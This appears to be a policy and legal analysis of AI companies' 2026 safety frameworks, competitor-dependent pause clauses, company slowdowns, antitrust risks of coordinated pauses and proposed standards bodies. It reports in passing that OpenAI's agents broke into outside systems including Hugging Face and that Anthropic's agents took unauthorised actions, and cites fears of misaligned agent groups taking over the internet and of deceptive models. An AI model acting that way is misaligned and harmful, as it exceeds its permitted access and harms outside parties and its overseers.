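On 24 February 2026 the company replaced it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the measures Anthropic plans to take regardless of its competitors from those it recommends for the whole industry. The recommendations are much more demanding. For example, a developer of the most capable models should be able to argue convincingly that even well-funded attackers could not steal a model or misuse it to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic writes of these recommendations that "we cannot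 commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic still promises to delay a model in two situations. Both concern "highly capable" models, which it defines roughly as models that could compress two years of AI progress into one. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will wait until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. It also promises to try to match any competitor's better safeguard that would cost it no more, but it does not promise to delay a model to do so.

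Neither promise to delay covers a close race in which one competitor is careless, or in which Anthropic can't tell whether one is. This is the most dangerous situation according to the race argument, and a single careless competitor is enough to create it. In the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic added that it would "strongly consider pausing" in other cases too, which leaves the decision to its managers.

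Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons for the change. First, it had hoped that a model reaching a dangerous threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but its tests often couldn't settle whether a model had reached one. For instance, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, and more thorough laboratory studies took so long that stronger models were available before they ended. Second, the federal government had done little about AI safety. Third, one company might find it impossible to provide the safeguards for future models. Anthropic cited the research organisation RAND, which says its highest security standard for models is not currently achievable and will probably require help from national security agencies.

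Only part of this concerns competitors, since unclear tests would make the old promise hard to apply even if Anthropic had no rivals. Semafor, citing *Time*, reported a blunter reason from an executive, who said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Anthropic added some duties at the same time. It must publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months and, in some cases, have outside experts review it. If the company believes AI poses a high risk across the industry and defends going ahead partly by pointing to its rivals, it must make that argument publicly and explain how its safeguards compare with theirs. When that argument is a major reason for the decision, the board and a separate trust that oversees the company must both approve the report.

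OpenAI had added its own clause ten months earlier. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows the company to lower its requirements for a type of danger if a competitor develops or releases a dangerously capable system of that type without comparable safeguards. The reasoning is that the rival has already raised the risk and OpenAI's safeguards can do less to reduce it. The company must first "rigorously confirm" what the rival has done. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and remain more protective than the rival.

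OpenAI's and Anthropic's clauses place the burden of proof on opposite sides. OpenAI stays bound unless it can show that a rival has been careless, while Anthropic's second promise binds it only if it can show that all relevant rivals have been careful. Companies seldom know much about one another's precautions, and when in doubt, OpenAI has to keep its safeguards while Anthropic is free to go ahead. This difference could therefore matter more than any other in the wording.

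OpenAI's conditions are also weak in places. The requirement to remain more protective than a rival is easy to meet if the rival is careless. The rule against increasing overall risk is a better limit, but a company could satisfy it by arguing that its contribution is small. If four companies each add half a percentage point to the chance of a disaster, each can call its share negligible, even though together they have added 2 points.

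### Similar conditions at Google DeepMind and Meta

In the February 2025 version of its framework, Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It reasoned that some protections do little for society unless every relevant developer applies them. This is plausible for security against theft, since a thief who can't steal one company's model may be able to steal a rival's. Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, has also warned that pressure to outpace rivals can lead to reckless decisions, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*.

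Meta's framework of the same month depended on rivals in a less obvious way. It reserved its strictest category, which called for stopping development, for models that would uniquely enable a catastrophe. If a competitor's model already offered the same help, Meta's own might not fall into that category. OpenAI avoids this problem for biological and chemical weapons by comparing its models with the tools available in 2021, so a competitor's later release can't make its models seem less dangerous.

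### An escape or an offer?

Critics see the clauses as a way out of a promise that had become burdensome. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that many people who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now consider any AI company's safety promises worthless. Max Tegmark, who leads the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that the companies had created the race themselves by holding off broad regulation for years. He said the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law.

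The companies' defenders can reply that a conditional promise may work better than an unconditional one. If company A in the example promises to be careful whatever happens, B can rush and collect 68. If A promises to be careful only as long as B is, B gets 47.5 by being careful and 40 by rushing. A's conditional promise sounds weaker, but it produces the safer result because it gives B a reason to be careful.

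But this works only if B responds. Anthropic also claims that pausing alone could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The example doesn't support this claim. Once B has rushed, A gains 23 by rushing too, but this raises the risk from 15 to 20 per cent.

To reverse that result, a careful company near the front would have to reduce the danger from others, perhaps by inventing safeguards that they copy or by persuading governments to act. Anthropic offers some evidence for this. It says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of its first, and that some companies later introduced filters like Anthropic's against biological weapons. But all of this began while Anthropic's promise to pause was still unconditional, so the evidence supports setting a strict example at least as well as it supports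 keeping up with careless rivals.

A clause that is a genuine offer rather than an escape tells rivals what they have to do to accept it. Anthropic asks them for "strong arguments" that they have contained catastrophic risk, and admits that it will often lack the information to know whether its conditions apply. A rival that wanted to accept would have trouble finding out how. OpenAI's clause comes closer to the matching promise in the example, because OpenAI has to identify a particular failure by a rival before it responds. It must also announce any use of the clause, so outsiders could judge whether the rival's conduct justified the change.

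A company that breaks promises only because it fears losing its lead should still keep the ones that give rivals no advantage. In 2023 Anthropic committed to define its fourth level of safeguards by the time it reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that in May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4 under the third level without having published everything the original promise called for. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated and pointed to an October 2024 revision. Anthropic later added that its current policy did define the capabilities that would require the fourth level, though it lacked the detailed warning tests originally promised. Writing those tests would have taken staff time but would hardly have let a rival take the lead, so this case fits the critics' account better.

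The most informative test would come when a condition was clearly met. If Anthropic had an undisputed lead and delayed a highly capable model until it could make its safety case, the clause would have constrained it. If it found each time that its lead was too small or the evidence too weak, the critics would be right. Support for a law that binds the company itself is a further sign of good faith, because the law would make rivals behave the same way, which the company says it needs. That sign is less reliable, since a large company may also gain from a law that burdens smaller ones.

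For now, Anthropic's stated reasons fit a conditional offer better than the clause's wording does. The wording is too vague for a rival to rely on, and it leaves Anthropic to judge whether each condition is met. The clause can therefore do little to stop a race, though this doesn't prove bad faith.

### Employees who asked for a way to slow down

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into outside systems, employees of the leading AI companies published a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". According to Fortune (2026), more than 1,200 people signed it, including Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety Anca Dragan. They asked the US government to help build the means to slow AI development if that became necessary.

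Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reprinted the petition, whose signatories warned that AI might soon automate AI research and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control it. They wrote that society might need to buy time, but that each company and country was "under intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* called this problem a prisoner's dilemma, the game in the two-company example. It also reported that OpenAI had helped shape the petition's language.

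The petition is good evidence that senior people in competing companies see their situation much as the models describe it. It is weaker evidence of what they would do, because signing committed nobody to slow down. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, objected that "They could just stop". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* quoted him and described the suspicion that large companies use such letters to keep out new competitors, which it called a charge, not a proven motive.

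Sinofsky would be wrong if the race argument were the whole truth, because a company that stopped alone would only help its rivals. But within a few weeks, OpenAI announced that it had stopped some of its work.

### Companies that slowed down anyway

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes what the company did after the attack on Hugging Face. The company immediately stopped using its most advanced models in research wherever they could run code or reach the internet, then restored this work in stages under new controls. It also paused reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold.

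The company reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no total. It said its new monitoring system uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. If the system raises an alarm and staff can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes, they are supposed to pause the activity.

OpenAI did this without any sign that its main rival would do the same. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that Anthropic had insisted only days earlier that its safety measures were good enough that it did not need to slow down. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic had no plan to release an internal model that appeared stronger than its best product, but was not slowing development broadly. On 1 September Anthropic disclosed that it too had temporarily paused some training and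 security tests after its own agents took unauthorised actions, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

OpenAI had strong reasons of its own to stop, though a company that thought only about the race would have kept going. Its agents had just attacked another company, it risked lawsuits and new laws if they did so again, and a model that can break into other people's networks can also break into OpenAI's. The pause fits the studies of the chemical industry, which suggest that firms prevent the accidents whose costs they bear themselves.

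OpenAI's framework may also have played a part. It requires the company to halt further development of a model with "Critical" abilities until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI concluded on 7 August that its next model, Astra, might be at that level for cyberattacks, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on 1 September that it was. OpenAI had let training and tests continue if they met its strictest security requirements, while a significant number of other tasks waited. Whether that amounts to the required halt depends on when OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards, which the company judged for itself. On 28 September it stopped the rollout of a later version, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its own researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

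Anthropic's next delay is harder to explain as a response to an immediate threat to the company. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that it had postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. He said no security or safety incident, or credible suspicion of one, prompted the decision. Mathur reports that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work and had fixed over 18,000 security problems in its systems. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, the company had also stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public, and Amodei wrote of "costly delays".

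Six weeks is a real concession if rivals are close, since it would use up half of a three-month lead. Anthropic had also gone public only 11 days earlier, and its new shareholders might object. But the delay also has commercial benefits. Better security protects Anthropic's models, and a reputation for caution may attract customers and strengthen Amodei's case for the joint slowdown he had proposed in September.

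Neither company's clause on competitors' behavior required any of these delays. Anthropic chose to delay outside the two situations in which its policy promises a delay, or at least did not say that either applied. The episode therefore supports the company's statement that it remains free to pause, but it is not evidence that the framework would make it pause.

The delays also give some idea of how much competition limits restraint. In the same essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build later ones, to keep each model from immediately speeding up the creation of its successor. He recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days, and UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* attributes the difference to pressure from investors and competitors. Acting alone, Anthropic thus adopted less than a quarter of the wait its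 chief executive recommends. He said that the company might lengthen it over time. If Anthropic does so while its rivals impose no wait, competition will have been a weaker constraint than the petition's signatories believed.

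## Can AI companies lawfully agree to slow down for safety?

Anthropic and OpenAI decided on their 2026 delays separately, as any company may. A pacing agreement, in which AI companies jointly slow the growth of model capabilities, is legally much riskier because it resembles an agreement among competitors to produce less. Courts usually treat agreements to produce less as illegal per se, which means the companies' reasons are no defense. No American court has yet ruled on a pacing agreement. Other industries have often argued in court that restricting competition was good for the public, and judges have seldom accepted the argument, though they have left some room for narrow rules that help customers.

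### Codes that their authors defended as good for the public

*Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation* (O'Keefe, 2021) cites a 1941 Supreme Court case to show that correcting a market failure does not generally excuse restricting competition. The Fashion Originators' Guild of America wanted to stop cheap copies of its members' dresses, which neither patents nor copyright protected. Members refused to sell to shops that stocked copies. The Guild inspected shops, ran tribunals to decide whether a dress was a copy, and fined members who broke the boycott. It argued that copying was dishonest and hurt the whole trade. The Court ruled against the Guild, holding that even if copying was wrong under state law, a group of companies could not set up a private system of justice to suppress it.

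The National Society of Professional Engineers had a defence much closer to the one AI companies would use. Its code forbade members to bid against each other on price. The society argued that price competition would tempt engineers to bid too low and then do inferior work, endangering the public. O'Keefe points out that this argument closely resembles models of an AI race, in which competition leads companies to spend too little on safety.

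In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected the engineers' defence without deciding whether they were right about the danger. Congress had chosen competition when it passed the Sherman Act, so judges could not ask whether competition was good or bad in a particular industry. The Court called the engineers' argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It added that an exception for dangerous goods and services would amount to repealing the law.

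The engineers had defended a ban on competitive bidding for all projects, whether safe or dangerous. The Court found this much too broad, but accepted that some ethical rules might regulate competition or even promote it. An argument that competition makes companies careless is therefore almost certain to fail, though companies would have a better chance if they argued that a particular product is dangerous.

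The National Association of Broadcasters' code shows why judges distrust limits on output even when the public might like them. The code limited how many minutes of commercials a television station could show in an hour and how often it could interrupt a programme. Stations with less advertising time to sell can charge more for it, and the Justice Department sued. In 1982 a federal judge, Harold Greene, found one of the code's rules illegal per se. That rule kept most advertisers from promoting two products in a commercial shorter than a minute, so some had to buy more time than they wanted. Greene left the other limits for a trial, but the association settled first and then abandoned the code.

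The Supreme Court was more lenient with the California Dental Association in 1999. The association's code restricted advertisements that promised low prices, and a lower court had found the restrictions unlawful after only a brief analysis. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that they needed a fuller examination under the rule of reason. Patients can't easily compare treatments or judge a dentist's work, so a rule against misleading advertisements might help them choose and so improve competition. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which had brought the case, eventually lost.

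The dentists could claim a benefit to their own patients, but the greatest benefits of slowing AI might go to people who never use it. Suppose that a joint pause costs customers 100 million by delaying improvements, saves them 30 million by removing faults, and prevents an expected 500 million of harm to everyone else. Society gains 430 million, but a court that counts only the effects on competition and customers will weigh the 30 million against the 100 million and reject the agreement. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, thinks a court might be more lenient because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on outsiders, though none of these cases establishes that it would.

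### Why an effective agreement is easier to attack

As the earlier example of two racing companies showed, an agreement to slow down needs reliable checking, so the companies would want firm commitments, inspections and penalties. But these measures would also provide evidence of the agreement. A signed commitment would prove that the companies agreed, an inspector's checklist would show what they agreed to, and a penalty would show that they were serious. Felstead regards this as the central legal difficulty with a coordinated pause.

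Other codes have had the same problem. The Fashion Guild's tribunals and fines made its boycott effective, but they also helped get it ruled illegal. Hollywood's trade association would probably have broken antitrust law if it had collected the fine in its Production Code. A joint statement is legally safest when it is so vague that it doesn't require any company to do anything.

Companies may also avoid an agreement that they could successfully defend in court. A friendly administration can choose not to prosecute, but state attorneys general and private customers can still sue, and the companies may need years to win. Suppose a slowdown makes a $20-a-month service worth 10 per cent less to its 10 million subscribers. They lose $240 million in a year. If the plaintiffs win, antitrust law triples that to $720 million, and they can collect all of it from any one of the companies.

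### Amodei's plan and the replies to it

Anthropic's chief executive set off the present dispute on 12 September 2026 with *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and progress had become drastically faster since roughly that summer. The second was that the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a group of misaligned AI agents could do. Amodei feared that in six to 12 months a more capable group could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

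Amodei also said he had not supported a pause in 2023 because models were then too weak to deceive anyone or act independently, so researchers could have learned little from studying them. Current models show many of the faults that worry researchers, and he thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. He wanted companies to keep training models, but slowly enough for safety work to keep up.

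His plan had three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, and Anthropic committed to this immediately. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, their governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Only the second step requires competitors to agree with one another. The law firm Holland & Knight describes what they might agree on. One possibility is a checkpoint, under which a model that can break into software at a certain rate must pass specified safety tests before the company develops it further. Companies could also limit the computing power they use for training, or how far they let AI improve AI. Amodei acknowledged the legal problem. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*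 quotes his request that the government mediate, or at least "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly supported him the same day. According to Parekh (2026), in *'All Together Now' in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon's 'Blip 3.0'*, Microsoft's Satya Nadella did too, while Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells AI chips, had come out against a slowdown two days earlier. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to admit outside evaluators too, but said his company did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption. Business Today reported that his colleague Chris Lehane also thought the companies could work together on safety without one. An exemption is probably unnecessary for admitting evaluators and for much safety research, but an agreement to limit the speed of AI development is much more likely to need one.

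David Sacks, the adviser to President Trump, answered that Anthropic and OpenAI could slow down without anyone's permission. In a post reprinted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), he wrote, "Stop pretending antitrust law has to be suspended so you can form a cartel." He argued that caution was good business because customers wanted reliable products and a damaging cyberattack would expose the companies to huge lawsuits.

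Sacks was right that each company can legally slow down alone, and both have done so to some extent. But he also described them as a duopoly, so each has an obvious rival to worry about. In the same post he wrote that the easiest way to avoid building superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it". If the two companies took that advice together, they would be making the kind of agreement antitrust lawyers warn against.

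### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September, six days after the essay appeared, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reported their claim that the companies had illegally agreed to coordinate a slowdown, mostly through the public exchange on 12 September. The plaintiffs allege that subscribers will get less for their money if AI improves more slowly than it would have under competition.

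The plaintiffs do not deny that AI may be dangerous. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026), they accept that any company may slow down for safety on its own and that all of them may ask the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption. They object to the companies acting together without such an exemption. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* quotes their complaint that this "substitutes collective restraint for individual accountability".

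To win, the plaintiffs must first prove an agreement. They say coordination began by July, when senior staff at several companies signed the "Pacing the Frontier" petition. But the petition asked governments to act, and the law allows competitors to lobby together. Altman's reply in September endorsed pacing and promised outside evaluators, but named no speed limit or date. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) also notes that companies do not break the law merely by watching one another and behaving alike.

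An agreement can be illegal even if it is never written down, and making an offer in public does not make it legal. In 2006 the FTC acted against Valassis, a company that printed newspaper advertising inserts, after its chief executive used a call with investors to invite a rival to end a price war. Business Today reported that the AI companies had also been talking in private, partly about a joint standards body, and those conversations could matter more than their public posts.

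The companies' later conduct does not look much like the result of a deal. For example, Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model to build the next one is much shorter than Amodei recommends. If the companies had secretly agreed on a wait, Anthropic would have had less reason to settle for such a short one.

The plaintiffs must also show that the agreement harmed them, which is difficult when the harm is an improvement that never arrived. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) describes a similar problem in a case where consumers claimed that Google's deals to be the default search engine had held back innovation. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claim because they had no evidence that better search engines would otherwise have been available. AI subscribers can at least point to delays that the companies announced. But OpenAI's pauses in August came before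 Amodei's essay, and OpenAI and Anthropic each gave their own security reasons for slowing down.

The case is still at an early stage. SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the other defendants and send its part of the dispute to arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed on 27 October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reported on 16 November that the judge had refused to separate the company. The ruling was procedural and did not decide whether the companies had agreed to anything.

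### Three ways to organise a pause

The legal risk depends heavily on how companies arrange a slowdown. In 2023 the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme that begins with testing advanced models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops training it and working on similar models. Other developers learn of the failure and pause similar work. Researchers then investigate the danger and add safeguards, and work resumes once the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

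Suppose company A discovers that its new model can break into well-defended computer networks. Company B is training a similar model and hasn't tested it yet. Whether B can lawfully stop training depends on why it stops.

In the voluntary version, company A pauses and announces what it found. Company B is free to continue, though the public may press it to stop. Felstead sees little antitrust risk because neither company has promised the other anything. But B may use the time to overtake A, so A may decide not to pause.

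Companies could try to strengthen this version by each publishing a promise to pause if the others do. The clauses in their safety frameworks that depend on what competitors do already come close to this. Each promise might be lawful alone, but a court could see promises written to fit together as an offer and its acceptance. The risk would grow if executives had discussed the wording beforehand.

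A shared auditor is a middle option. A and B each sign a separate contract with the auditor, which tests both companies' models. If A's model fails, the auditor tells A to stop and B to stop similar work. Felstead thinks the companies could reasonably argue for the rule of reason if the auditor is independent and its tests require little judgement. But B has still promised to produce less if A's model fails, and B signed knowing that A had made the same promise.

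Courts have recently disagreed about a comparable arrangement in which competing hotels used the same pricing software. Legal 500 reports that a federal appeals court revived a case against Atlantic City casino-hotels in July 2026, partly because each allegedly knew that its competitors were giving the software private data. Another appeals court had upheld the dismissal of a similar case from Las Vegas in 2025, although the arguments there were somewhat different. That court's decisions bind the California judge who is hearing the subscribers' lawsuit. Separate contracts with a middleman don't guarantee that an arrangement is lawful, though an auditor that tells companies when to stop differs from software that recommends room prices.

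The companies could reduce the risk by dropping the promise to stop when a competitor's model fails. If A's model failed, A would pause and the auditor would promptly test B's model. B would pause only if its own model failed too. If the two models really were similar, both companies would soon stop, each because its own model had failed. The public would lose the protection of an immediate pause at B, but the arrangement would look much more like an ordinary safety standard, which courts generally judge under the rule of reason.

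A formal pausing agreement is the version with the most legal risk. Companies A and B contract with each other to have their models tested, report failures and stop work until they meet the thresholds. This gives B the clearest duty to stop and a plaintiff the clearest evidence. If a court classed the contract as a naked restriction on output, Holland & Knight expects that a safety justification would probably not make it lawful.

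A and B could argue against that classification. Felstead notes that judges sometimes decline to apply the per se rule to an arrangement they have little experience with, or where competitors must cooperate for a product to exist, as sports teams must agree on the rules of a game. A pause in AI training is new, but it is harder to argue that the product requires cooperation, since AI companies already sell models without it. Even under the rule of reason, A and B would have to explain why the Court's answer to the engineers did not apply to them.

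The scope of the agreement also matters. A pause on models that can break into networks addresses a specific danger and ends when the companies have dealt with it. A cap on all progress would also hold back improvements in translation or medical research. The cap might be the better policy if nobody can predict which abilities will be dangerous, but defending it in court would come much closer to the argument that competition itself is unsafe.

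### A code of ethics for AI engineers

O'Keefe suggests that engineers, rather than companies, could make the agreement. A professional association, like those for doctors and lawyers, would adopt a code forbidding its members to build unsafe AI. He concludes from the engineers', dentists' and similar cases that courts may apply the rule of reason to a profession's code if it does not directly restrict price or output and tries to correct a market failure.

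He argues that a ban on unsafe AI could meet these conditions. Engineering is a recognised profession. The code would prohibit a defective product without setting how much AI anyone may build. And engineers know far more than their customers about whether a system is safe, just as dentists know more than their patients. Engineering ethics already forbid some work. In one case, the engineers' society decided that a member could not write software that would understate pollution from power stations.

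O'Keefe acknowledges a serious limit to the argument. Only benefits to customers count, so the code can't be justified by the risk to the general public. The argument fits a rule against selling AI agents that delete their users' files, because buyers can't easily check for that fault. It gives less support to a rule against models that could help someone start a pandemic, because that rule would protect many more people but few of them would be customers in the relevant sense.

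Two other conditions look harder to meet now than when O'Keefe wrote in 2021. He thought engineers arguably had no financial interest in such a code, but many employees of AI companies own shares in them. And if the code declared every model above a certain capability unsafe, a judge might well see it as a disguised limit on output.

O'Keefe also relies on a case about the American Medical Association, whose code kept doctors from working with chiropractors on the ground that chiropractic was unscientific. In 1983 an appeals court held that the code should not be condemned automatically. The association still lost after a trial, partly because it had not shown that a less restrictive measure would have failed to protect patients. This approach, called the rule of reason, lets those who write a code try to justify it. O'Keefe claims only that there is a plausible argument for applying it to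 an agreement among AI companies.

### Guidance and advance review

In November 2026, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust experts whether an agreement to slow AI for safety needed special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the antitrust agencies could help (*AI & Antitrust*, 2026). The answers are anonymous opinions from experts the Chamber chose, so the reasons are more useful than the balance of votes.

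One reason was that industries, as an expert recalled, had often set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. The expert warned against making this easier. Steel companies, for example, packed a fire-safety meeting, and carmakers were accused of delaying pollution controls. Every proposed remedy therefore has to protect real safety work without also protecting companies that simply want to compete less.

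Guidance from the Justice Department and the FTC carries a fairly low risk of doing so. The agencies could explain which kinds of cooperation they consider acceptable and when they would judge a pause under the rule of reason. In December 2024, they withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors as outdated. In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, Felstead (2026) suggests bringing these back with explicit protection for AI safety research. The agencies have since opened a public inquiry into new guidelines.

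Restoring the old text would not be enough to protect a pacing agreement. Its main "safety zone" covered competitors with a combined market share of no more than 20 per cent, which would exclude the leading AI companies, and it did not cover agreements that were illegal per se. New guidance could address AI directly, but it would not bind judges, state governments or customers who sued. It would therefore do little to shield a cartel, and would give honest companies only limited assurance.

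One of the Chamber's experts objected that guidance telling officials to weigh a loss of competition against a gain in safety might contradict the Supreme Court's decision in the engineers' case. It could also encourage other industries to ask for similar credit for their own good causes. Guidance is therefore easier to defend when it explains how to cooperate without restricting competition much, for example by sharing test methods or accident reports.

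Companies can get a more specific answer by requesting a business review letter. They describe a plan to the Justice Department, which tells them whether it currently intends to challenge it. Several of the Chamber's experts favoured this approach, and one stressed that the answers would have to be prompt. In 2020, the antitrust agencies promised to answer requests about COVID-19 projects within seven days of receiving the necessary information.

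A letter would protect little collusion, because it covers only the plan that the companies disclosed and the department can change its mind. To apply for one, the companies would have to say what triggers a pause, who decides when it ends and what information they exchange, which would also show whether their plan was workable. If they could not explain why they needed to discuss release dates, for instance, the department could tell them to leave that out. Customers could still sue over an approved plan, but the companies would have evidence that they had acted openly.

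### Changing the law

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already gives joint research some protection. It requires courts to judge qualifying projects under the rule of reason. Companies that notify the government of a project are also liable only for the actual harm, so the $720 million in the earlier example would fall to $240 million. The act could cover joint testing and much of the exchange of safety research, but it expressly excludes agreements to restrict output.

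Felstead proposes that Congress amend it to allow restrictions that demonstrably reduce a risk, such as a newly discovered dangerous capability, under a transparent process with time limits and reviews. The companies would still have to defend their agreement under the rule of reason, so the amendment would protect less collusion than a full exemption. But if the companies decided which restrictions reduced risk, they could describe almost any delay as a safety measure.

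An exemption would go further, because customers and state governments could no longer challenge the protected conduct under federal antitrust law. Felstead bases the exemption on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which lets companies exchange information about cyber threats without breaking antitrust law. A similar exemption for information about dangerous AI behaviour would be fairly easy to limit, because a company can warn a competitor that a training method makes models deceptive without revealing when it will release its next product.

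Amodei's request may be broader than that. He used the phrase "safety conversations", but Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, described the request as a waiver for rivals to discuss joint limits on the pace of development. Such discussions could easily cover computing budgets and release plans, and companies would need the same information to stop competing. The European carmakers who agreed to limit how well their cars cleaned exhaust did so at regular technical meetings.

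Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, dismissed the request for an exemption as a ruse, but the available evidence doesn't establish that. The lawsuit filed within a week of the essay showed that the legal risk is real, and a company that wanted a secret cartel would have little reason to ask for permission in public. However, a sincere request can produce a law that other companies abuse.

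An exemption would need strict conditions. The Defense Production Act, which the federal government used during the pandemic to let companies coordinate medical supplies, is a stricter model than the cybersecurity law. It protects companies only when they follow a government-approved agreement, and the Attorney General must first find that no less anticompetitive agreement would achieve the same purpose. For AI, Congress could also require officials to attend every meeting, and it could set the exemption to expire after a year or two unless Congress renewed it. These conditions would help only if the officials understood the technology well enough to recognise an unnecessary restriction.

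Informal approval from the White House would not give AI companies antitrust immunity. In 1940, oil companies that had jointly propped up the price of petrol argued that federal officials had known of the plan and gone along with it, but the Supreme Court held that this gave them no immunity. President Trump's signature on the September accord therefore would not protect its members if they used it to coordinate a slowdown.

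A law requiring companies to pause would avoid most of these difficulties. If a statute required every developer to stop when a model reached a certain threshold, each company could comply without an agreement with its rivals. Felstead calls action by Congress the cleanest solution, though the least likely one in the near term. One of the Chamber's experts also preferred regulation, arguing that the major developers had already shown they lacked the incentive to protect the public on their own.

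Amodei moved closer to this position in a second essay on 30 November. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) summarises the law he wants. The law would require risk assessments when a company starts to train a frontier model, when it starts to use the model internally, and before release. Government agencies or approved outsiders would test and audit the models, and officials could block training or use if the risk was unacceptable. Companies would have to give independent evaluators access similar to employees'. They would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successor, and the regulator could extend the wait. States could set stricter rules in many areas, and companies that followed the law could still be liable for negligence.

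None of this requires AI companies to discuss their plans with one another, so it would do little to protect ordinary collusion. A law can still favour the companies that ask for it. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that Amodei's proposed regulations would burden newcomers that can't afford to comply. Amodei would apply the rules only to companies at or near the frontier, which would spare most small firms until they caught up. The waiting period also looks like a poor way to hold back weaker rivals, because it would delay whichever company had just made the biggest advance. The audits deserve more suspicion, because their cost could burden a new competitor more than it would Anthropic.

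## Would an AI industry standards body serve the public or its founders?

An agreement on safety standards is usually easier to defend in court than an agreement to slow AI development. AI companies already have a trade association that works on safety, and six companies have signed the accord with President Trump. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic now plan to create a body that would write standards for the most advanced AI. Those standards could affect both how safe AI systems are and who can afford to sell them.

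### What exists and what the companies plan

In July 2023, Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic founded the Frontier Model Forum, a trade association that coordinates its members' work on managing risks. According to Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, every major frontier developer except Elon Musk's xAI belonged to it by April 2026. But Thomas notes that the Forum has no authority from Congress, no compulsory membership and no government supervisor, so a developer that dislikes its advice can ignore it or leave.

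*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. Each company should monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and make sure they don't break into other systems. An internal team should check that these controls work, and an outside auditor or evaluator should check them again. A committee of independent directors should receive reports from all three layers and make sure the company fixes any problems they identify.

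Companies check their financial accounts in much the same way, but financial auditors work to common accounting rules. The accord doesn't name a common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so each company can choose its own.

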